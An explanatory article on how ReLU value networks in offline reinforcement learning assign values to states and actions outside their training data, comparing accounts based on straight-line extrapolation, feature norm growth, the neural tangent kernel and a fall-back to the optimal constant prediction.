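# How ReLU value networks score states they never visited: linear extrapolation, feature norm growth and feature co-adaptation

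## What a value network learns and why it also scores states it never saw

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from reward which actions to take. At each step the agent receives a state s (such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot, or the screen of a video game), takes an action a, collects a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. Its policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. Many standard methods also train a value network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow a state, or an action in that state. The network is a mathematical function, so it returns a number for any input of the right shape, including states and actions that were not in its training data. Training uses some of these estimates for unseen inputs, and so does the agent when it chooses actions. Large errors in them can ruin a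 policy even when the training data is good.

"Reward ahead" has an exact meaning, the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so an estimate of 5,000 must be wrong. Value divergence occurs when estimates grow far past any such limit.

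### The temporal-difference update

The Q-function has a recursive property: the value of a pair (s, a) equals the expected reward plus γ times the value of the pair that comes next. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns that property into a training rule. For a table with one entry per pair, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, write the rule as

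Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a′)), with a′ = π(s′)

α is the learning rate. The part in the last brackets is called the bootstrapped target because it contains the learner's own estimate at the next state. The target minus the current estimate is the TD error, δ. Suppose the current estimate is 12, the reward is 1, the next estimate is 20, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The target is 19, the TD error is 7, and the estimate rises to 12.7.

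A network has no separate entries to overwrite, only parameters θ that all inputs share. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, give the corresponding step:

θ ← θ + α δ ∇Q(s, a)

The gradient ∇Q(s, a) is the direction in parameter space that raises Q(s, a) fastest. The step treats the target as fixed, even though it also depends on θ. Most implementations reduce this problem by computing the target from a delayed copy of the network, called the target network, but the target still moves during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says these methods are unstable because they typically do not minimize any fixed objective.

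The rule trains the value at (s, a) but only reads the value at (s′, a′). The dataset supplies s, a, r and s′, but it may not contain a′, which comes from the current policy or, in Q-learning, is the action with the highest estimated value at s′. For example, a log of cautious driving may contain only braking at some junction, while the current policy would accelerate there. The target then includes the value of accelerating at that junction, which no update has trained. In offline reinforcement learning, no later update will train it either, because the agent learns from a fixed dataset with no new interaction.

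### Three kinds of unsupported input

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions for a sound target, one on the next state and one on the next action. If either is broken, the target includes an untrained value. A state that appears nowhere in the data is a separate case.

The driving example is an unseen action at a seen state. When the dataset holds complete episodes, almost every next state is also the starting state of another transition, so only the action is missing. *SMAC* (2026) still describes value errors of this sort as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. *DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes out-of-sample actions, which are missing from the dataset but could have come from the policy that collected it, from out-of-distribution actions, which that policy would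 hardly ever take. In its tests, out-of-sample next actions alone were enough to change how the network trained. When states are continuous, exact repeats are rare, so whether a state counts as seen is a matter of degree. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026) therefore pools the actions recorded at the k nearest dataset states and counts an action as unsupported if it falls outside that pool.

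A state can also occur only as a successor, which happens wherever the data break off before an episode has ended. (A true end of episode causes no problem, since the target then contains no next value.) The network is never trained on any action at such a state. Sims and colleagues found that model-based offline methods create these states. These methods learn a simulator from the dataset and train the agent on short simulated runs, often of one to five steps, that start from recorded states. Some states can be reached only on the last step of a run, so they enter the training data as s′ and never as s.

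Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics, which should have helped. On a walking task with good data, a leading method called MOBILE fell from a score of 115 to about 8, where 100 is roughly expert level. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the score barely moved. Simulator errors cannot explain the failure, because the true dynamics have none. Inflated rewards cannot explain it either. In runs with the learned simulator and no penalty for uncertainty, value estimates passed 10¹⁰ while rewards stayed at about 4 per step, and they calculate that real returns of that size would need rewards near 10⁸.

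The last group is states that appear nowhere in the data, not even as successors. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) studies environments where familiar objects appear in new combinations that more data from the training environment would never include. The Q-function gave these states values similar to those of familiar states, which the paper takes as a sign of memorization. Under the update rule, such values cannot corrupt training, because no target uses them. They do harm later, when the agent reaches such a state and has to act on them. From here on, an "unvisited state" is a state whose value the network was never trained to predict, whether or not it appeared as a successor.

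### Features, feature norm and the neural tangent kernel

The networks at issue mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z): it works like a one-way valve, passing positive signals unchanged and blocking the rest. Their last step is a simple weighted sum. In the notation of Kumar and colleagues,

Q(x) = w·φ(x)

where x is the input (a state, or a state and an action together) and w is a vector of weights that all inputs share. The features φ(x) are the outputs of the last hidden layer. They amount to a learned description of the input, to which w attaches prices. The feature norm, ‖φ(x)‖, is the length of that vector, and measures how strongly the last hidden layer responds to the input overall. With w = (1, 2) and φ(x) = (3, 1), the value is 5; double the features to (6, 2) and it is 10. Since w is the same everywhere, one input can outscore another only if its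 features are longer or point more nearly along w.

Features describe the prediction at one moment. To see how training at one input changes the prediction at another, researchers use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. It is the dot product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs:

k(x̄, x) = ∇Q(x̄)·∇Q(x)

The kernel k(x̄, x) measures how strongly an update at x affects the prediction at x̄. Achiam and colleagues show that a small update at x changes the prediction at x̄ by approximately α · k(x̄, x) · δ. If k(x̄, x) is half of k(x, x), an update that raises the value at x by 2 raises the value at x̄ by about 1, even if x̄ is not in the data.

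A table is the limiting case in which the NTK between different inputs is zero, so entries missing from the data keep their initial values. In a network, the values of unseen inputs change during training, with no data to correct them. Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width, so these changes can be calculated there. In networks of practical size, the NTK changes as the network learns. The gradient of Q with respect to the last-layer weights w is φ(x), so the last layer contributes φ(x̄)·φ(x) to the NTK. Longer or better aligned feature vectors therefore strengthen that layer's part of the link between two inputs.

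### How an error travels

The spurious value of an input that the data do not support is its estimated value minus its true value. As an invented example, suppose that an unsupported successor has a spurious value of 10 and that γ is 0.9. If training fits its targets exactly, the estimate for the pair one step earlier is 9 too high, because its target includes 0.9 times the successor's estimate. The estimate for the pair before that is 8.1 too high. Sims and colleagues state that, in general, an error ε at the last step of a run of length k adds γ^(k−t) · ε at step t, although their proof strictly gives an upper bound that also includes the fitting error at each step. A spurious value of −10 would make the earlier estimates too low by the same amounts.

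At γ = 0.9 the error halves in about seven steps. At 0.99, a common setting, it takes about 69, so one wrong successor value can distort the values of a long stretch of well-recorded experience. Giving more weight to the transitions that the current policy favours does not fix this because, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out, reweighting cannot reconstruct state-action pairs missing from the data.

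Still, an error that shrinks at every step does not turn 10 into 10¹⁰. Part of the problem comes from choosing the action with the highest estimate. Suppose three actions are each worth 5 and the network scores them 3, 5 and 7. The errors average zero, but the agent takes the third action and puts 7 into the target. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that what they call extrapolation error need not be biased upwards, but maximization can make it a persistent source of overestimation.

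An agent that chooses by estimated value will therefore favour inputs whose values it overestimates. If it can act in the world, it partly corrects this error by trying the overestimated action, getting a lower reward than it predicted and training on the result. An offline agent can't make this correction. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training two agents at once on identical data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with only one of them choosing the actions that produced the data. The other agent did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. When an offline agent was trained on expert data, it soon chose actions the expert had not taken, and its estimates also diverged.

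Sims and colleagues observed the drift directly in a toy world where the agent moves around a plane. The agent improved for about 25 epochs (rounds of training), then began moving toward places it had no data on. Its final policy was to move toward an arbitrary unvisited state regardless of the reward. When they inserted the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states over training, the failure disappeared. This is very strong causal evidence by the field's standards, though it comes from a two-dimensional world where the correct values are known.

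### The deadly triad

Values can also diverge without maximization. In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named three ingredients that can together cause divergence: function approximation (a network instead of a table), bootstrapping, and off-policy data (data produced by a policy other than the one being evaluated). They called this combination the deadly triad, and textbooks such as *Learning to Play* (2026) still teach it under that name.

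van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain it with an example from 1997 that has two states and no maximization at all. State 1 leads to state 2, every reward is zero, and one weight w sets both values: w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. The right answer is w = 0. Now train on state 1 only. Its target is γ · 2w, so whenever γ is above ½ the target lies further from zero than the estimate. Start at w = 1 with γ = 0.9 and fit each target exactly, and w goes to 1.8, then 3.24, then 5.83. State 2 is a state seen only as a successor. Its error does not fade as it passes back, because each correction at state 1 enlarges it. If training also covered state 2 as often as the agent passes through it, w would settle at zero.

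In Achiam and colleagues' analysis, the three ingredients are factors in one expression for the change in all Q-values at once, which is approximately α K D (T − Q). K is the matrix of NTK values, D holds the frequency of each pair in the data, and T holds the bootstrapped targets. A pair with a zero in D gets no correction of its own, so its value changes only through corrections to other pairs, by amounts that depend on K.

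Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens by training many variants of the deep Q-network, an early and influential value network, on 57 Atari games where no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates above 100. Estimates often exceeded a million, but they typically came back down, and no run's estimates grew without bound. The agents kept collecting new data, so the result gives little reassurance about offline learning. It does show that the triad is a list of risk factors, which is not enough to predict the value a network will give a particular unvisited state.

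For a state-action pair outside the dataset, *For SALE* (2023) calls the network's output "effectively a guess". What determines the sign and size of that guess is an open question with four proposed answers. The simplest is that a ReLU network extends the trend in its values at the edge of the data in a straight line. A rival account is that predictions far from the data move towards the constant that would give the lowest average loss if the network ignored its input. Kumar and colleagues attribute the guess to bootstrapping, which in their theory makes the feature vectors on the two sides of an update longer or more alike. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, attribute it to a feedback loop in which raising a value inside the data raises the value of a distant input by more, which in turn raises the next target.

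## The view that value continues in a straight line beyond the data

The simplest of the four accounts rests first on the architecture, before any training. Each ReLU unit is linear except at the point where it switches on, so a network built from such units is a patchwork of flat pieces, and with finitely many units it has finitely many pieces. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the network inside one piece as

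f(x) = V x + a

V holds the slopes and a is an offset. Both depend only on which hidden units are switched on, so a piece ends where some unit switches on or off. Every piece is convex, so a straight path cannot leave it and come back. A ray that runs outward from the origin forever therefore passes through each piece at most once. Because there are only finitely many pieces, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the prediction changes linearly with distance from the origin.

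A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to see this (the example is invented):

f(x) = relu(x) − 0.5·relu(x − 0.5)

Suppose the training data cover the interval from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 up to x = 0.5, where the second unit switches on, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after that. There are no more bends, so the slope stays at 0.5 past x = 1.

| x | Features φ(x) | Feature norm | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
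| −3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (edge of the data) | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| 5 | (5, 4.5) | 6.73 | 2.75 |
| 10 | (10, 9.5) | 13.79 | 5.25 |

The extrapolation slope, the change in the prediction per unit of distance beyond the data, is 0.5 to the right and 0 to the left. The weights w = (1, −0.5) are the same in every row, so the prediction rises to the right only because the feature vector gets longer. The feature norm grows here because the input grows, without any bootstrapping.

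This account needs the line to continue the trend at the edge of the data, but the architecture guarantees only that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear along a ray. Adding a third unit, −relu(x − 3), doesn't change the fit, because the unit outputs zero on all the training data, but it lowers f(5) to 0.75 and makes the line beyond x = 3 slope downward. Training can't correct this, because a unit that is off on every training input receives no gradient. Whether the line continues the trend therefore depends on the weights that training produces.

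### The theorem of Xu and colleagues

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, brought training into the analysis. Their Theorem 1 covers a two-layer ReLU network (one hidden layer) that gradient descent fits with squared loss in the "NTK regime". In that regime the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling and learns in infinitely small steps. Choose a direction v, go out from the origin to the point tv, then take a further step of length h. The theorem states that

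[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞

and that the difference from β_v falls below any chosen ε once t is of order 1/ε. In other words, doubling the distance halves the bound on how far the local slope can differ from its final value. The number β_v is the extrapolation slope in direction v. It depends on the training data and on the direction, so one network can rise along one ray and fall along another.

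The proof uses the fact that a network trained in this regime equals a weighted sum of fixed features, with the smallest weights that fit the data. These are the kernel's features, which are infinite in number and differ from the last-layer features φ. Each has a random direction u and is on only where u·[x, 1] ≥ 0, where the appended 1 is the bias input. A feature is linear in x while it is on, so all curvature comes from features switching on or off.

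At the point tv, a feature's switch depends on the sign of u·[tv, 1], which is also the sign of u·[v, 1/t]. As t grows, 1/t shrinks and more of the switches match their settings for [v, 0]. The share that still differ is proportional to the angle between [v, 1/t] and [v, 0], which is at most a constant divided by t. If v has length 1, that share is 25% at t = 1, about 3% at t = 10 and about 0.3% at t = 100 (calculated here, not taken from the paper).

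A few features that switch far from the origin could still bend the line, because each is large when it switches. Xu and colleagues show that the share of features switching between tv and (t + h)v falls like h/(t(t + h)). The size of these features relative to the step grows only like t/h, so their combined effect on the slope falls toward zero like 1/(t + h).

Xu and colleagues stress that this result does not follow from the network having finitely many linear pieces. Finitely many pieces guarantee a last bend but don't limit how far out it is. In the three-unit example, it could be at 3 million instead of 3. An infinitely wide network may also have infinitely many pieces. The theorem gives a rate of convergence and relates the final slope to the training data.

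The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the rate, which depends on the data and the direction, so experiments are needed to find how soon a real network becomes nearly linear. The rays also start at the origin. If a dataset lies far to one side of the origin, moving away from the data may not be the same as moving outward along a ray.

### How straight, and how soon

Xu and colleagues trained networks of ordinary size, with two or four layers of 64 to 512 units, on four kinds of nonlinear function. These were quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots, and the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the inputs. The functions had 1, 2 or 8 inputs. The 20,000 training examples all lay within 0.5 or 1 of the origin, measured either along each axis or in straight-line distance.

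They tested more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings. For each combination, they drew 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 predictions along each one, from the edge of the data out to roughly ten times its range. They then fitted a straight line to each direction's predictions and measured the fit with R², which equals 1 for a perfect line. More than 96% of the R² values were above 0.99, according to the appendix, though the main text says "always". By a separate calculation, a parabola measured over the same stretch would score about 0.96 and a square root about 0.98, so a network that continued either target's curve would have scored below 0.99.

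As the theorem implies, the networks did not extrapolate the quadratics, cosines or square roots accurately beyond the data. With suitable settings they could extrapolate the L1 norm, because it is linear along each ray from the origin, even though it bends at every axis.

This account claims that predictions beyond the data continue the trend at the boundary, whereas a high R² shows only that they form a line. The most direct evidence for the claim comes from Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They trained plain ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, each from five random starts, and plotted the predictions well beyond the data. The plain networks' predictions typically continued the local trend near the boundary, while those of versions with layer normalization levelled off. The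 finding about the trend rests on plots from three one-dimensional toy problems, so it supports the account only at a small scale.

### When the straight line is the right one

If the true function is linear, continuing in a straight line beyond the data could be exactly right. Xu and colleagues found that this depends on where the data lie. Their Lemma 1 shows that, for d inputs, a two-layer network in the NTK regime recovers a linear target exactly, everywhere, from only 2d examples, provided these are d mutually perpendicular points and their negatives. They checked this by direct kernel calculation on 100 randomly rotated training sets, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

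Theorem 2 replaces the hand-picked points with a condition on the distribution. The region the data come from must contain a connected set that crosses every ray from the origin, as a box around the origin does. The trained network then converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, finite networks extrapolated linear targets well when the data covered all directions. The errors were much larger when one input was fixed at 0.1, or when some inputs were always positive or always negative. The two-unit network above suggests why. If the target is f(x) = x and the data contain only positive inputs, the data don't determine the slope on the negative side. The function relu(x) fits them perfectly but predicts 0 at x = −3, where the answer is −3.

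Offline datasets for reinforcement learning can easily break this condition. In the log of cautious driving, for example, acceleration is nearly constant, so a value network could learn the wrong slope for it even if the true value function were linear in acceleration. This is an inference from supervised experiments, as Xu and colleagues did not test value networks.

ReLU networks can also extrapolate a wider class of targets. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers |x| and extrapolates it with essentially no error, because |x| is made of straight pieces. They add that every bend in the target must lie within the range of the training data. A network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if trained on only three teeth, it would not produce the other forty-seven.

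### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues showed that the unbounded outer pieces also make ReLU classifiers highly confident far from the data. A classifier has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. On the last piece of a ray, each output is a straight line. If the lines have different slopes, the gap between the highest and the next grows without limit, and the probability of the top class approaches 1. Their Theorem 3.1 proves this for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes within a piece. They can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking that condition.

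Suppose two outputs start equal and rise at 0.5 and 0.2 per unit of distance. At distance 5 the gap is 1.5 and the confidence is 82%. At distance 50 the gap is 15 and the confidence exceeds 99.9999%, with no more evidence than before. Hein and colleagues point out that no method working only on the outputs can identify such inputs as unlike the training data, and that dividing the outputs by a constant to soften the probabilities does not help. Radial basis function networks, by contrast, add up bumps centred on the training points. Every bump fades with distance, so the probabilities become nearly equal.

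A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), changes the output stage by adding an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data, but the underlying ReLU network still ends in a single linear piece.

The same algebra applies to a value network with one output per action, such as the deep Q-network. Far enough along almost any ray, one action's estimated value exceeds the others by a margin that keeps growing, whatever the true values are. This too is an inference, and it has a limit. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem requires inputs that can grow indefinitely, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. The same restriction holds for an agent that reads a game screen, and for the action inputs of a robot whose motor commands have a fixed range. Speeds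 and positions are less tightly bounded.

### Deeper networks and other activations

The architectural result of Hein and colleagues holds for any number of layers, including convolutional layers, residual layers, and average or max pooling. The training result of Xu and colleagues, their Theorem 1, is proved only for two-layer networks. They say the technique may extend to more layers, and in their experiments the functions their four-layer networks learned also straightened beyond the training data.

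In 2025, Ziomek and colleagues proved a more general but weaker result. For infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, there is a finite training set for which the prediction, averaged over random initializations, is unbounded. Their proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions. The NTK between a distant input and each of these grows with distance, and the contributions cannot all cancel. The theorem shows that blow-up is possible at every depth, but not that it happens for a typical dataset.

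The shape of the extrapolation depends on the activation function. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width approaches a straight line along each direction, while a network of tanh units, whose output levels off on both sides, approaches a constant. They add that the same proof works for activations that resemble ReLU at large inputs, such as Leaky ReLU and Swish. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated best when the activation resembled the target function. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with squared activations extrapolated quadratics, but four-layer networks, whose extra layers produce higher-degree polynomials, did not.

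Rocha and colleagues found that the prediction of a network of GELU units can rise in both directions outside the training data, although a single unit rises on one side and goes to zero on the other. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in Transformers. They trained a network of 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3. Far from this range, the prediction had a slope of +5.50 on the right, determined by the 34 units with positive input weights, and −5.93 on the left, determined by the other 30. At x = 200 and x = −200, the prediction was about 1,100 and 1,180, where the target is 40,000.

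Across widths from 4 to 128, with three random starts each, 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights and flattened on the left. This agrees with the proof by Ziyin and colleagues, which allows a slope of zero, though zero was rare in this setting. A sigmoid network trained on the same task gave bounded predictions, but they levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the value of 9 at the edge of the data.

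Just beyond the data, up to x = 6, the GELU network stayed closer to the parabola than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, because its two smooth tails approximate a parabola over a short distance. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization, and they accept that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs often approach a constant instead.

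### A bound on the error, for a constructed network

*Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) gives a limit on how fast the prediction and the truth can separate. Suppose the target's slope never exceeds L and the inputs lie in the unit cube, where each coordinate is between 0 and 1. Then there is a ReLU network whose error at any point outside the cube is at most L times the distance to the cube, plus a small approximation error. If L is 2, the error three units outside the cube could reach about 6.

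Corollary 5.2, the formal version of this result, caps the second term once the distance exceeds the number of inputs. That cap can't hold for every target. The corollary also implies that the network's predictions stay bounded, so for the target f(x) = x the error must keep growing with distance. The version without the cap is safer to use.

The bound covers a network that Hong and Kratsios construct by hand, with almost all weights equal to 0, ½ or −½. It shows that a well-behaved network exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. In the same paper, they show how to build a ReLU network for any set of points with a single input that passes through every point, runs straight between neighbours and is flat beyond the first and last. A large enough ReLU network with one input can therefore always have a slope of zero outside the data. The networks that Ziomek and colleagues trained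 continued the local trend anyway, so that behaviour comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

### What the slope depends on

On this view, the prediction is a straight line far from the data, and its slope depends on the fit, especially near the edge of the data. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, proved a similar result for the gaps inside the data, where distant points have little effect on the local shape. He studied one-hidden-layer networks with a single input that pass through every data point with the smallest possible weights. Whether such a network bends between two neighbouring points, and which way, depends on the signs of the curvature estimated at those two points.

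This makes predictions beyond the data sensitive to small errors at its edge. In the two-unit example, f(0.9) = 0.70 and f(1) = 0.75, so the slope is 0.5 and the prediction at x = 5 is 2.75. If the last training value had been 0.80 and the network had fitted both points exactly, with a bend at 0.9, the slope would be 1 and the prediction 4.80. If the last value had been 0.65, the slope would be −0.5 and the prediction −1.35. Raising the edge value by 0.05 therefore raises the prediction by about two units, and lowering it by 0.10 lowers the prediction by about four units and makes it negative.

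Xu and colleagues assume fixed training labels, whereas a value network's targets move during training. Its predictions should still approach a straight line far from the data, at least in the NTK regime. There, each update at a training input x changes the prediction at a distant input x̄ in proportion to k(x̄, x), and for a two-layer ReLU network k(x̄, x) approaches a straight line as x̄ moves out along a ray. The sum of these changes therefore does too, whatever the TD errors were. (This is an inference from the two results; neither paper states it.) The slope does depend on the TD errors accumulated over training, which are measured against those moving targets. Whether it ends up too high or too low in real value networks is an empirical question.

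A fixed slope of ordinary size also cannot explain the worst failures. Sims and colleagues recorded value estimates above 10¹⁰, and a line would need a slope of 2 billion to reach 10¹⁰ at a distance of 5 from the data. If straight-line extrapolation contributes to these failures, something must keep making the line steeper during training.

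## The view that predictions fall back to a constant

The experiments behind the straight-line account mostly used networks with between one and eight inputs. An image has thousands. For inputs of that kind, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed a very different rule: as inputs grow less like the training data, predictions become more alike and move towards a single constant. They call it the optimal constant solution, the prediction that minimizes average training loss when the network has to ignore its input. For N training labels yᵢ and a loss function L,

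c* = the value of c that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

For squared loss, which most value networks use, c* is the mean label, so labels of 2, 4 and 9 give 5. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, c* is the frequency of each class in the training data. A classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs should therefore approach 50:50 on an image very unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues, however, proved that its confidence approaches 100% along almost any ray.

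Applied to a value network, the hypothesis fixes both the sign and the size of the spurious value. If training targets average 40, an unfamiliar state that is really worth 10 scores 30 too high, and one worth 70 scores 30 too low. (This is an inference with invented numbers.)

### The experiments

Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images and a transformer on text, using eight datasets in all, and tested them on shifted data. Some shifts were natural, such as sketches instead of photographs, skin lesions from patients in another country, or product reviews by different users. Others were artificial, such as blur or noise.

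The experiments used three loss functions. Classifiers used cross-entropy. Regression networks, which predicted quantities such as a person's age, used a Gaussian loss, under which the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The third group used squared loss to predict rewards: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This set-up is closest to a value network, since each output estimates the reward for an action, although no next state follows. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The constant predictions are therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining.

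To measure how far a dataset had shifted, they trained a separate, simple discriminator to tell it apart from the training data. The score is the average probability the discriminator gives that the shifted examples are shifted. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the discriminator separates them perfectly. Predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant on datasets with higher scores, and this trend held across the losses, architectures and types of shift. On noisy images, the reward network's outputs approached the constants above, so an agent that chose the action with the highest output abstained more and more often.

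A classifier whose outputs merely shrank towards zero would also look less confident. The Gaussian networks are evidence against that explanation, because their predicted standard deviation rose with the shift. The text result is weaker evidence, because Kang and colleagues strengthened the shift by keeping only the shifted reviews that the model misclassified, and models are often unsure about such reviews even without a shift. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the discriminator measures how different the inputs are, not how hard they are for the network. A subset of the training images with one feature in common could score highly even if the network handled it well.

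Kang and colleagues report two exceptions, and in both the features grew instead of shrinking. The first is adversarial inputs, which are images changed in the direction that most increases the loss. On handwritten digits, these pushed predictions further from the constant than ordinary digits did. The second is impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over an image. A network that predicted age from faces moved toward the constant when the faces were blurred, but it predicted higher and higher ages as impulse noise increased. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

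### How features shrink

Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix, adds a bias (a learned number that is the same for every input) and applies the ReLU. The proposed explanation is that, after training, the matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, in which the features of familiar inputs mostly lie. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, and the matrix largely cancels that part. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it again. By the last layers, little of the input remains, so the biases mostly determine the output.

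Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated digits and noisy photographs. In the later layers, the norm of the product of weights and features fell as the rotation or noise increased, and the effect strengthened with depth. The share of the features that lay in the weight matrix's strongest directions also fell. When they set the input to one of the last layers to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the network's output was close to the optimal constant. The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs and in smaller networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or no normalization.

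Other work supports parts of this view. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reported that unfamiliar inputs of bounded size gather near one point in feature space, and *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) found that the features of unfamiliar images lie closer to the origin than those of familiar ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that a transformer for tabular data gives all sufficiently distant inputs the same prediction in the limit, but it cautions that this is the end point of a trend and does not describe any particular experiment.

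However, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that features do not always shrink on unfamiliar inputs. In a range of ImageNet models, natural photographs from outside the training distribution often had longer last-layer features than familiar photographs, while noise images tended to have shorter ones. A short feature vector is therefore an unreliable sign that a state is unfamiliar. Longer features could still produce a near-constant output if they pointed away from the directions the output weights use, but Müller and Hein were studying how to detect unfamiliar images and did not measure how far outputs were from the constant.

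### What the theory proves

Kang and colleagues' theory covers deep ReLU networks without biases, which are called homogeneous because multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. The networks classify inputs of length at most 1 as −1 or +1. They are trained with an exponential loss, in infinitely small steps, until they fit every example.

Earlier results show that such training favours the smallest weights that still separate the classes by a fixed margin. Kang and colleagues argue that in deep, wide networks this leaves each weight matrix responding to little more than one direction. Their Theorem 4.1 supposes that, at some layer, the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average component of at most ε along that direction. The average size of the output is then at most about

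C₀ · (ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L + 1)/L))

L is the number of layers, C₀ caps the product of the layers' weight norms, and C₂ is another constant. The first term expresses the mechanism that less overlap allows less output. With C₂ fixed, the second term approaches 1 as layers are added, so the bound approaches C₀(1 + ε). C₀ is already the largest output that the weights permit for an input of length 1, so for very deep networks the stated bound does not show that the output shrinks at all. The paper does not include this calculation.

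A second result covers networks with one bias added at the output. Training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples with the smallest margin. If those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, the bias approximates the optimal constant. The proof relies on margins, which squared loss does not have, so it doesn't apply to a value network trained with that loss. The measurements on trained networks are better evidence for the mechanism than the theorems.

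### Two ways to be far from the data

A ReLU network without biases is also homogeneous in its input: doubling the input doubles the output. So the same network can shrink its features when an input changes direction and enlarge them when the input gets longer. A small invented example, with a bias of 5, has both behaviours:

f(x) = 5 + 2·relu(x₁) − 2·relu(−x₁)

Suppose that in the training data x₂ is always 0 and x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The mean label is then 5, which is also the bias.

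| Input (x₁, x₂) | Change from (1, 0) | Feature norm | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 7 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | turned by 53°, same length | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| (0, 1) | turned by 90°, same length | 0 | 5 |
| (10, 0) | ten times as long | 10 | 25 |

The prediction returns to the mean label when the input vector's direction moves away from the data, but continues linearly when the vector is scaled up. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers scaling, whereas corrupting an image is closer to changing direction because pixel values are bounded. The two accounts therefore conflict much less than they appear to.

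In 2026, Rocha and colleagues gave three reasons why some networks approach a constant instead of diverging: softmax bounds a classifier's outputs, normalization layers bound the activations, and a distant high-dimensional input can leave the output dependent on little more than the network's bias. They limited their claim of divergence to unnormalized regression networks with few inputs because none of these reasons applies there.

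The 2023 experiments suggest that the third reason, the input, matters most. The reward networks approached their constants even though their outputs were unbounded, and the features also shrank in networks without normalization. The experiments do not separate the effect of the input's many dimensions from that of its bounded size. Rocha and colleagues add that falling back to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than a runaway one.

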